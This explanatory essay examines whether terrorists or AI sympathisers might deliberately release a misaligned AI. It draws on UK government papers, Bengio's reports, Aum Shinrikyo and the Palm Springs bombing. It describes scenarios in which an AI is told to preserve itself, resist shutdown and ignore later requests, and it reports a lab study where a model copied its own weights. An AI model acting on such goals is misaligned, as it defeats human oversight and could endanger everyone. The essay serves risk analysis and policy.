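# Terrorists and AI sympathisers as threat actors: could someone deliberately release a misaligned AI?

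## The claim, its source and what would have to be true

In writing on AI risk, "loss of control" means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Most researchers who worry about this have in mind an accident in which a developer builds a capable system that ends up pursuing something the developer never intended and resists correction. Some threat models (accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what could stop it) also include people who would cause loss of control on purpose. Terrorists might do it to inflict harm, and others might do it because they see machines as humanity's rightful heirs or think an AI deserves its freedom.

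The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, includes a four-sentence version of the claim. The government did not present the paper as policy. The sentences on deliberate release are part of a discussion of AI systems actively reducing human control, and the government warned that experts disagree about how likely that is.

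### The 2023 passage and its footnotes

According to the government, an AI system could take control away from people only if it were disposed to do so and capable enough to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could arise by accident, from goals that nobody meant the system to have, or from a bad actor's instructions. The four sentences begin with the second possibility.

The government writes that such a person could give an AI an objective, such as self-preservation, that causes it to reduce human control. An AI told to keep itself running has a reason to avoid shutdown, copy itself elsewhere and hide its activity, even if nobody tells it to fight its overseers, because all of this makes it more likely to survive. In support, the government cites an FAQ and July 2023 US Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning.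 In his essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio writes that the most dangerous scenario is an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce. He adds that people will probably be able to state goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give a harmful one to a sufficiently advanced system.

The government also says some terrorist groups may simply want to harm society at large or "raise their profile". Its footnote cites CONTEST, the Home Office's counter-terrorism strategy, but the government names no group here that has considered releasing an AI. A group that wants publicity needs an audience and the credit, and an uncontrolled AI is a poor way to get either. A wish to do harm fits the scenario better, though people who want to do harm usually have a particular victim in mind, and nobody can rely on an uncontrolled AI to spare the attacker's own side. The scenario best fits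 an omnicidal actor, meaning someone who wants all or nearly all of humanity dead, but the government does not single out such people.

It then says that some people regard future advanced AI systems as "natural successors to humanity", and cites a 2023 talk by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who argues for letting AI succeed us, along with material on accelerationism. People with this view, called successionists, think that AI replacing humanity is good, or at least that nobody should resist it. Only some of them would act on the belief, and the passage contains no evidence that any has. Successionists can welcome the change and wait for it, and those who expect AI to replace humanity anyway have little reason to risk prison to speed it up.

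The passage ends with the possibility that bad actors might dismantle safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as refusal training, filters and account monitoring. In a footnote, the government adds that if some safeguards limit what a system can do, people who discard them could end up running more capable systems than responsible people do. This holds only if the safeguard reduces capability and the bad actor starts from a comparable model. Removing a filter on dangerous topics, for example, lets a system give answers that were previously blocked but doesn't make it more capable.

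The government passage does not use the term "AI sympathisers". It comes from a press paraphrase, Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, which lists the culprits as "terrorists who want to watch the world burn" and AI sympathizers with a theory about machines and evolution. This changes the original meaning. The government described groups that wanted to do harm or get noticed, and people who hold a belief about the future. The paraphrase turns them into people who want everything destroyed and people who would take an AI's side. The label is still useful if it is defined as someone who might help an AI escape human control for the AI's sake or for the sake of what it would become. This definition includes successionists who act on their belief, as well as a person with no view about evolution who believes that a company is mistreating a particular chatbot.

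### How the claim changed by 2026

The governments at Bletchley Park also agreed to support an international scientific review of AI risks, chaired by Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) drew on 96 experts and includes a figure that gives deliberate release its own branch. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to supervise, or stop supervising them because they trust the results. In active loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. The figure then divides the active kind by whether someone designed or instructed the system to behave that way. Researchers have focused mostly on cases where nobody did. This report uses "directed loss of control" to mean loss of control that happens because a person designed or instructed the AI to escape or undermine human control.

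The accompanying text lists the motives in a different order. It begins with the ethical view, which Bengio attributes to some AI researchers, that humanity should cede control to superior AI systems. It then adds a desire to cause harm and a motive missing from the 2023 passage, the desire to protect an AI system's operation against outside interference. Where the government wrote of groups, Bengio writes of a single motivated person who, given a sufficiently capable system and no adequate safeguards, might cede control by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests. The instruction to ignore later requests matters most, because it removes the control the owner would otherwise keep and leaves nobody able to call the system off.

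Bengio acknowledges that hardly any work has been done on safeguards against intentional loss of control, and that there is limited evidence about how many actors would want to cause it.

A year later, in the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) covered the topic again, more briefly. The motives they give are malicious intent and the belief that less human control over AI is desirable. They add a newer concern that, as people form stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons. They drop the example of a lone person with a pair of instructions. They also state more uncertainty than before, now about both how common such motives are and whether people who have them could direct future AI systems to undermine control. They write that accidental misalignment is the more common concern.

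Between October 2023 and February 2026, the list of motives grew longer and the wording became more cautious. None of the three passages includes a case of anyone trying to release a misaligned AI deliberately. The passages are also not independent confirmations, because Bengio chaired both editions of the report, sat on the panel that reviewed the government's 2023 paper, and is the source cited in that paper's footnote on self-preservation.

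### A weapon, or something set loose

A person can do great harm with an AI that stays under his control. The UK government treats this separately, as misuse, and discusses cyberattacks, disinformation and help with biological or chemical weapons. The concern there is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI than with other sources. Someone who releases an AI gives up control of it, and it would be strange for most attackers to want that.

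In the 2025 report, Bengio defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. This gives a usable test: a system is a weapon if the person who started it can still halt it, however destructive its task, and out of control if nobody can. The line is hardest to draw with AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a command line. Someone might set an agent a destructive task and never look at it again. Nobody is directing that agent, but he could still stop it by closing the program, and the company whose model it runs on could stop it too, so this is neglect rather than loss of control.

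Writers on the subject easily switch between the two ideas. Bengio's essay begins with a person who builds a rogue AI whose explicit goal is to destroy humanity, and a few lines later describes a genocidal person who asks a rogue AI to find ways of doing so. An AI that takes such requests is following orders. The difference matters for defence because arresting a man in the middle of an AI-assisted attack probably stops it, but the arrest comes too late if he has already released a system that can survive without him. It also matters for motive, because a group with demands needs a threat it can withdraw.

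### Misaligned with whom?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Under this definition, an AI that faithfully carries out a terrorist's instructions is misaligned, because although it does what the terrorist wants, it conflicts with the intentions of the company that trained it and of nearly everyone else. Bengio acknowledges that the word can refer to the intentions of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole. But in discussing accidental loss of control, he uses a narrower sense, in which the system conflicts with the intentions of both its developers and its users. The terrorist's AI is not misaligned in that sense, because it does what its user intends. Both editions of the report therefore treat direction by a person and misalignment as separate routes to the same outcome.

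"Deliberately releasing a misaligned AI" can describe two different acts. Someone might give an AI a harmful goal and make it unstoppable, or they might come across an AI that already has its own goals, which conflict with its developer's, and release it.

Training does not reliably give an AI the goal its trainer intended, which is a problem for anyone trying to give it a harmful goal, just as it is for developers. In one experiment that Bengio describes, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin that was always in the same spot in a video game. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. An omnicidal actor needs the AI to keep pursuing his goal after it stops obeying him. If it escapes and just quietly accumulates computing power, his attack has failed, at least for the time being. A sympathiser who wants an AI to follow its own goals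 does not have this problem, and may even prefer a system that disobeys him. His project is therefore less technically demanding, though it is also less clear that it would end in catastrophe.

### Five conditions

Directed loss of control can happen on a scale that matters only if five conditions all hold. Someone must have a reason to want an uncontrolled AI. They must have access to a capable model, and its safeguards must be gone. The AI must be able to persist, and defenders must fail to stop it.

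Analysts describe a threat actor (a person, group or state that might cause a given harm) by motive, resources and access. Someone who deliberately released a misaligned AI would need an unusual motive. Bengio lists anger, hatred, conspiracy theories, religious cults, sociopathy and psychotic episodes as sources of violence. These can explain why a person kills, but not why he would choose an AI he can't control over a bomb or an AI that obeys him. Bengio explains the choice by the scale of the harm. Individuals have lacked the means to harm humanity as a whole, and a publicly available recipe for a rogue AI would supply them. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, takes huge capital and expertise and destroys a city or a region.

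If such a recipe existed, he argues, one or a few genocidal people would be enough. If *n* people try independently and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a hundred people and a one-in-a-thousand chance each (invented figures), that comes to about 9.5 per cent. The number of motivated people therefore matters a great deal, and both editions of the international report leave it open. The formula also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the attempts would not be independent. Everyone who tries faces much the same models and defences, and while no available model can persist, *p* is zero for all of them.

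**Access and safeguards.** These two conditions tend to be met together, because someone who has their own copy of a model has gone a long way towards getting past its safeguards. A company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor how people use it and withdraw access. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The UK government noted in 2023 that people could fine-tune such models relatively cheaply to remove their safety features, and that private use would probably go undetected. Employees or outsiders who steal a copy of a model also escape the company's monitoring.

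**Persistence.** The evidence in early 2026 was mostly reassuring. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require, and that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, a model did copy code and weights to new servers, after researchers had presented them to it as its own. The report also reproduces test results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but had mixed results on others. This assessment is a poor guide to later systems, because newer models had replaced both of those tested by the time the report appeared and, according to the report, the length of task that agents can manage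 had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

It also concerned AIs working alone. In the directed case the AI has an accomplice who can show identification, open accounts and pay for servers, so it needs less capability at the start. But an AI that depends on one person's bank card lasts only as long as that person stays free, and it has not fully escaped until it can replace them.

**Failed defence.** An AI that nobody can find or switch off satisfies the definition of loss of control even if it accomplishes nothing, but a catastrophe requires more. Bengio points out that computer viruses have long spread widely and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a companion to the 2023 paper, says that an AI posing an existential risk would need to gain or be given some control over systems with significant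 impacts, such as weapons or finance, and then manipulate them while making countermeasures ineffective. A lone sympathiser cannot hand over a power grid or payments network that he does not run, so his AI would have to break in. An insider might be able to give it access. As safeguards improve, an escaping AI needs to be more capable, and Bengio expects some AI progress to help people oversee other AI systems.

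### The objection that this is a distraction

According to Gizmodo, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, considers it irresponsible even to suggest such threats, because doing so diverts attention from real, pressing and solvable harms. The UK government cites an article by Bender and Alex Hanna for this complaint and for a separate one, that researchers cannot properly assess how plausible hypothetical future scenarios are.

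The UK government partly agreed with Bender about attention. It wrote in the annex that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient, but argued that work on today's risks is likely to be good preparation for some future ones. That argument applies fairly well to deliberate release, because account monitoring that catches fraudsters could also catch someone trying to set an agent loose, and security that keeps a model away from criminals also keeps it away from zealots. But these measures do nothing for a job applicant whom a biased hiring system has turned down. Since public money and political attention are limited, Bender's complaint still has some force against any measure that would guard only against deliberate release.

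Bengio wrote in 2025 that if AI progress is extremely rapid, waiting until the risk of losing control becomes clear might leave too little time to prepare, although policymakers should also weigh the downsides of preparing for something that may never happen. In an earlier essay he went further and argued that the threat from a genocidal individual is reason enough by itself to "invest massively" in policy and research. His argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it assumes that the recipe for a rogue AI he warns about is public, and he concedes in the same essay that AI was not yet powerful enough for the scenario.

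The plausibility objection is harder to answer, because directed loss of control depends on two conjectures, one about people and one about machines. Further argument about hypothetical villains will not settle it, but the conjecture about people can at least be checked against real cases. Some people have wanted the world to end and have had money, scientists and years to work on it.

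## Aum Shinrikyo: a group that wanted to bring about the end of the world

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded it in the mid-1980s, and it attracted young, educated people who found Japanese working life empty. Asahara came to want a war that would end the existing world. He had money, scientists and about five years to start one.

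### How the doctrine changed

Asahara's prophecies became darker as the group grew. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says that in 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the group spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

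Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who interviewed former members, explained Aum's theology to Shainberg in the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle*. Asahara taught that bad karma had defiled everyone outside the group, and that killing them was compassionate because it improved their next life. Several former members described the same vision to Lifton, in which cities burn and fall into the sea while a small group of Aum practitioners goes on meditating in a quiet corner. They expected to lead whatever came afterwards.

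*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) calls this outlook cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can replace it. Many religious movements have held some version of this belief and waited for it to come true, but Asahara decided to act. His aims were partly worldly. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) describes them as a war between the United States and Japan and the fall of the Japanese government.

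By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, and Lifton puts its Russian following at 30,000. Fewer than 3,000 of the Japanese members were full-time devotees, and most ordinary members knew nothing about the weapons. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the attacks and killings. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* estimates the group's wealth at $1 billion.

Earlier crimes had tied these people to Asahara. In 1988 he had followers secretly dispose of the body of a man who had accidentally drowned during a ritual, and early the next year they killed the man's best friend, who was trying to leave. Later in 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime made the inner circle less inhibited about the next, and that leaving became hard for people who had already taken part in murder.

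### The weapons programmes

After the election defeat, Asahara ordered his followers to acquire botulinum toxin, and in 1992 they turned to anthrax. They sprayed what they had made near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, not even members who had accidentally exposed themselves. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) notes that no other group had tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale, and that Aum failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff.

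Some of the group's other projects were closer to science fiction. Members were interested in plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, travelled to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium.

The chemical programme did produce a working weapon. In 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto to kill judges hearing a commercial dispute that involved the group. Fox News' *Study* reported that the judges survived, but that the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building. The attack on the Tokyo subway the following March killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000. Other death counts differ slightly.

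Lifton describes the subway attack as an improvised response to news that a police raid was coming. The group had planned a far larger release over Tokyo for that November, which he thinks could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions. Asahara hoped it would set off a third world war.

Aum's sarin attack in Matsumoto was meant to influence a court case, and its attack in Tokyo was meant to hold off the police. These were the two sarin attacks that killed people, and neither was itself an attempt to end the world. Aum had an apocalyptic doctrine, but it also had property, lawsuits and leaders who wanted to stay out of prison. These ordinary concerns largely determined when and where it used sarin, the only one of its weapons that worked.

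### Why the biological programme failed

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues investigated the programmes and published their findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They interviewed former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. Bleek, a specialist in weapons proliferation, worked on the early stages of the research and later summarised it.

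Much of their explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn on the job and can't easily write down. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said at its launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the launch, adds that Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and his co-authors thought that people making conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years.

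Poor management made the lack of skill harder to correct. Senior members did much of the work themselves, even driving the trucks. They also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, which made it hard for him to learn what was going wrong. After repeated failures, he concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Secrecy also hampered the group. Its members avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because they feared that police could trace a purchase after an attack. In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal, without knowing that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The group took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig and his co-authors call the police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", and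 the record supports them. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the group's buildings, officers collected samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. Even so, occasional police activity frightened the group into shelving its programmes several times.

Bleek thinks Aum had so many problems that solving any one of them would not have been enough for it to succeed. Danzig was more worried that its members kept returning to biological weapons after failures that looked almost comic. He compared the threat from such cults to Russian roulette, in which one chamber eventually turns out to be loaded.

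### What AI would have changed

An AI model could have given Aum's scientists knowledge that somebody had already written down, but not practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a randomised trial how much difference help from an AI model makes at the laboratory bench.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each participant worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the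 filters that screen for dangerous content.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) without it, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences in the main laboratory tasks was statistically significant in the full sample. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits Danzig's point about hands-on skill.

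So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They later calculated that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also caution against estimating the worst that frontier AI could do from a trial of mid-2025 models. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because they provided the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist group would have to obtain without attracting attention.

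The trial's results may not apply to Aum's scientists, mainly because they were not novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from a model because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Endo was competent in one field but worked in a neighbouring one, and a model with broad written knowledge might narrow that sort of gap.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. The company considered the model capable of helping with known weapons (its CB-1 threshold) but below the threshold for helping to create novel ones (CB-2), though it was less sure of this than for earlier models. This description fits Aum much better, because Aum worked with known agents and few non-state groups have ever been as well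 resourced.

The trial and the statement are compatible, since they concern different people and models released about a year apart. Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do in a laboratory, while Anthropic gave a judgement about its own product, with no figure comparable to the 1.4. Still, the trial offers little reassurance about what a group like Aum could do with a 2026 model.

Olvera is more sceptical and thinks that tacit knowledge remains a real barrier for people who work without a mentor, although automated laboratories may eventually lower it. In a comment on the essay, a reader who had worked with DNA replied that most of the work needs less delicate technique than Olvera claims, and that Aum was a case of "freakish incompetence". A website comment is a weak source, but the reader is right that one badly run cult is little evidence of how others would fare.

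AI would have helped less with the group's management. Even if Endo had learned from a model that his product was useless, he would still have had a reason to hide that from Asahara. With AI, the group might have needed fewer outside specialists, which would have lowered the risk of exposure. But the group would not buy bacteria from a supplier for fear of leaving a trace, so its members would also have hesitated to type their plans into a company's chatbot.

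### Whether Aum would have released an AI it could not direct

All of this help would have left Asahara in charge of his weapons. He would not have been in charge of an uncontrolled AI, and his goals gave him a strong reason not to release one. Unlike an omnicidal actor, he wanted to rule a changed world, and his followers had to survive to inherit it. An uncontrolled AI might not spare them or accept his authority. If it brought down the Japanese government and went on gathering power, he would have faced a rival he understood less well than the government.

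Kallenborn and Ackerman make a related point about RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Such a group has to rule out any method that would leave the planet uninhabitable. Aum may also have tried to protect its own people. Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular account and a weak source, reports that during an early attempt to wipe out the seat of government, Asahara was on the distant island of Okinawa with more than a thousand followers, waiting to emerge as the country's new leader.

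The trouble with this argument is that Asahara had chosen a world war as his means, and nobody can direct a world war either. He could not ensure that the missiles would miss his own compounds. He seems to have accepted the danger because he believed that the right people were destined to survive, and a leader who reasons this way about nuclear war could do the same about an AI. But it might have mattered to an aspiring ruler that a war eventually ends and leaves the survivors to fight over what remains, whereas an AI that could keep itself running would still be there.

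Aum seems more likely to have released a misaligned AI through miscalculation than as a deliberate gamble. Asahara's lieutenants told him what he wanted to hear about their weapons, and they would probably have done the same about an AI's loyalty. This habit helped to protect the public from the biological programme, because the weapons didn't work, but it could put the public in danger if the group had a capable AI. Suppose Asahara had told an AI to evade the police and resist shutdown by anyone except himself. If the exception for him had failed, the AI would have escaped his control too.

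Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that terrorists could ignore AI safety research and build a superintelligence (an AI better than people at every cognitive task) without safeguards. They consider this speculative, and write that much would depend on whether building one took a vast data centre or only a laptop and a cloud connection. They judge the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm by any means to be extremely low in the near to medium term.

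Desperation might also override the wish to rule. A leader who expects prison or execution has less to lose from releasing an AI he can't control, and he may be able to do it quickly if he already has a copy that can survive on its own. Lifton thinks Asahara may have become psychotic before the end. In the months before the subway attack, Asahara claimed that enemies had attacked him with sarin, and he looked for spies among his followers. But when the police closed in, the group used a hastily made batch of gas in what looks like an attempt to save itself, which is some evidence that it still wanted to survive.

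A group might also release an AI because it believed the AI was already on its side. Asahara claimed that the god Shiva had appeared to him and told him to lead an army of the gods, and one follower described a vision in which he and Asahara merged into a single person. People who think this way could come to see an AI as a divine instrument. They would then not count its disobedience as evidence against it, because they would not expect a god to take orders. A leader who released an AI out of reverence for it would be both a terrorist and an AI sympathiser. This is speculation about a cult of the 1990s. Its spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence, but no AI system of the time could have filled this role.

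## The Palm Springs bombing and the study of people who want humanity to end

Unlike Asahara, who expected a chosen few to survive the end of the world, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms in California, thought it would be better if nobody survived. On 17 May 2025 he drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and detonated it. He died in the explosion, which injured four other people, according to Hernandez (2025), in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died in*. The blast gutted the clinic. It also damaged buildings on several city blocks, according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). The clinic was closed that day, and its embryos survived.

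### What Bartkus believed and how he prepared

In the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, prosecutors describe Bartkus's ideology as a mixture of pro-mortalism, anti-natalism and opposition to the pro-life position. They say he thought that nobody should bring a person into existence without that person's consent, and that not existing is best.

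*Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) explains how antinatalism, efilism and promortalism build on one another. Antinatalism holds that having children is morally wrong or at least doubtful. Its best-known defender, the philosopher David Benatar, argues that people who never exist do not miss the pleasures they would have had, whereas people who exist have to suffer. Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, extends the argument to every creature that can feel, and concludes that all life should end. Promortalists add that it is better for such creatures to die sooner, whether or not they consent. In a manifesto attributed to him, Bartkus called himself a promortalist and wrote of ridding the planet of "the disease we call life".

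Preparations for the attack took months. According to the Justice Department, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions in January. Three days later, Daniel Park came to stay with him for two weeks, and prosecutors say the two spent time "running experiments" in a garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reported that the men had met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to human procreation. Prosecutors charged Park with providing material support to terrorists and alleged that he had sent Bartkus chemicals for explosives. Park died in custody on 24 June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source. His death would mean that the allegations against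 him will never go to trial.

We don't know how much the AI's answers added to what Bartkus could have found elsewhere, because the chat records show only what he wanted to know. On the prosecutors' account, his accomplice, Park, mattered more than the AI, because Park supplied materials and shared the work, which no chatbot could have done. Bartkus used the AI to look up information, and nothing suggests that he thought of it as a possible weapon itself.

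### What the FBI means by nihilistic violent extremism

The FBI said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". A few months earlier, federal authorities had begun to use a new term in court documents, nihilistic violent extremism (NVE). The FBI's definition, quoted by the law and policy site Just Security, covers people who commit crimes to further political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make society collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. One of the first cases concerned a Wisconsin teenager accused of murdering his parents and plotting to assassinate President Trump.

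Despite its name, nihilistic violent extremism (NVE) includes many cases that are not about wanting humanity to end. PolitiFact reported that in September 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee about 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk" of them into NVE. *The Frightening Reality of Online Predators*, a US Department of Justice notice to parents, uses the label for 764, a loose set of online networks whose members groom and coerce children. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the FBI was investigating more than 350 people tied to these networks. Someone who blackmails a child into self-harm does not necessarily want humanity to die out.

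In *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, published by Just Security, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, criticise the label. They use "nihilistic violence" for attacks with no overarching ideology, in which the attacker hates people or wants to be admired in an online community. The label's official definition requires a political, social or religious goal, which these attackers lack. Its other requirement, hatred of society, could apply to most extremists, including white supremacists and jihadists.

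They also think the FBI misjudged Bartkus. His moral theory led him to target the clinic, because he believed that bombing it would prevent future suffering. In posts attributed to him, he even called nihilists "sociopathic". The analysts are right, and the distinction matters for predicting what such a person might do with an AI. A sincere promortalist doesn't need anyone to stay alive, unlike someone who wants to be famous among admirers of school shooters.

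Nihilistic violence, as ISD defines it, is common enough to worry about. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) attributes 16 incidents to it, 22 per cent of the total and more than to any other identified motive. The researchers could not establish a motive in about half of the incidents.

*Killers without a cause* (Whoriskey, 2026), an English republication of a *Washington Post* analysis, looked at attackers who had explained themselves in writing. Of 17 attacks by such people in the United States between July 2024 and December 2025, six fitted something like a nihilist pattern, according to the Greek version, Zougla's *Δολοφόνοι χωρίς αιτία*. The *Post* puts Bartkus in its nihilist group, so its count is not comparable with ISD's.

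### Who would press the button?

Long before the bombing, Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that researchers who worry about human extinction had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly studied the people who might use them. Torres argued that the danger depends on the "agent-tool coupling", the combination of a technology and someone who would use it. A peaceable world full of doomsday weapons could be safer than a warlike world with only one.

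To find out which agents matter, Torres imagines a doomsday button within reach of every person on Earth. Someone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. This rules out most violent agents, because states want to survive, political terrorists want to change the world they live in, and even suicide bombers usually die so that their own group can go on living.

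Torres then sorts the remaining agents into five types. Ecoterrorists may want to save the rest of nature from people, and religious terrorists may believe that God wants the world destroyed. Idiosyncratic actors have a private grievance, and Torres thinks they could be the most numerous type. Rogue states are unlikely to want extinction but could impose a tyranny from which humanity never recovers. The fifth type is a superintelligent AI, which Torres counts as an agent because it could choose its own actions.

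Torres gives real examples and asks whether each person would have pressed the button. James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Like Bartkus, Lee hated procreation and attacked a small target. Torres says the same of the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school shooting in 1999, but only after supposing that their hatred of their schoolmates had spread to the whole world. That supposition assumes most of what Torres needs to show. A button also removes the need for money, skill and months of work, which give a person time to fail or reconsider.

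In 2016 Torres found no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill everyone. The members of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group who believed a spacecraft would collect them, killed only themselves. Aum Shinrikyo expected to survive. Bartkus wanted both, at least in his stated aims, but he was one man with an alleged helper, not a group.

Deliberate release is an odd case if AI itself counts as an agent. Torres notes that programmers could intentionally make a superintelligence hostile, and that they would then also count as dangerous agents, even though the AI did the killing. A man who plans to die in his attack normally has to finish everything first. For someone who is both suicidal and omnicidal, a misaligned AI that could keep itself running would have an advantage over a bomb, because it could go on acting for years after his death.

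### Three pathways to extinction

Kallenborn and Ackerman also start with motive. Besides the cathartic utopianism of groups like Aum, they describe two beliefs that could lead a group to attack all of humanity.

One is extreme environmentalism, the belief that people or their civilisation must go so that the rest of nature can flourish. Their precedent is a group called RISE. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter article by the same two researchers for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, places it in Chicago in the 1970s. RISE shows that groups, as well as disturbed individuals, can plan to kill nearly everyone, and that such groups can form without the internet or a chatbot. Like Asahara, though, RISE's members planned to survive.

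The other is strong negative utilitarianism, which holds that morality is about reducing suffering and gives little or no weight to happiness. Taken literally, it can imply that painlessly killing everyone would be right. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed this out in 1958, calling someone who would do this a "benevolent world-exploder". Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no violent group or individual had yet openly adopted the doctrine. Bartkus came close two years later, since he treated ending life as a way of ending suffering.

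The two researchers then set out three ways in which terrorists could contribute to human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation.

In an **existential attack**, the attackers try to cause the catastrophe themselves, either with their own weapon or by provoking others, for instance by tricking nuclear states into war. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider this plausible but say it would take extraordinary capability. They think engineered disease is the only existing technology that terrorists could conceivably produce and use for this purpose on their own.

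They discuss artificial superintelligence under the same heading. They write that a superintelligence controlled or inspired by terrorists could conceivably take over society, make the Earth unliveable by extracting its resources, or exterminate humanity. Even a system with no hostile goal, such as one built to calculate digits of pi, might seek unlimited resources and treat people as a threat. They put the immediate risk at zero because nobody has built a superintelligence. They expect the risk to jump as soon as somebody does, then grow as knowledge of how to build one spreads. If building one takes a huge data centre, the person to worry about is a radicalised computer scientist who already works there.

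In an **existential spoiler** attack, the danger already exists and the attackers sabotage whatever is holding it back. Their examples include a cult blowing up the rocket meant to deflect an asteroid, and someone removing the safeguards from a superintelligence. Removing the safeguards would take more technical understanding than attacking a summit, but they doubt that the skills would be unusual among terrorist organisations, or even among lone actors. A spoiler attack could succeed with modest means, but only if a danger such as an asteroid or a dangerous AI was present at the time.

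Terrorists can also cause systemic harm, unintentionally raising the risk of extinction through the way governments react. After a major attack, a state might hastily remove a superintelligence's safeguards and send it to hunt down the group responsible, and the AI might then become the greater threat. This requires the least from the terrorists, who may need only an ordinary attack, but much else has to go wrong afterwards.

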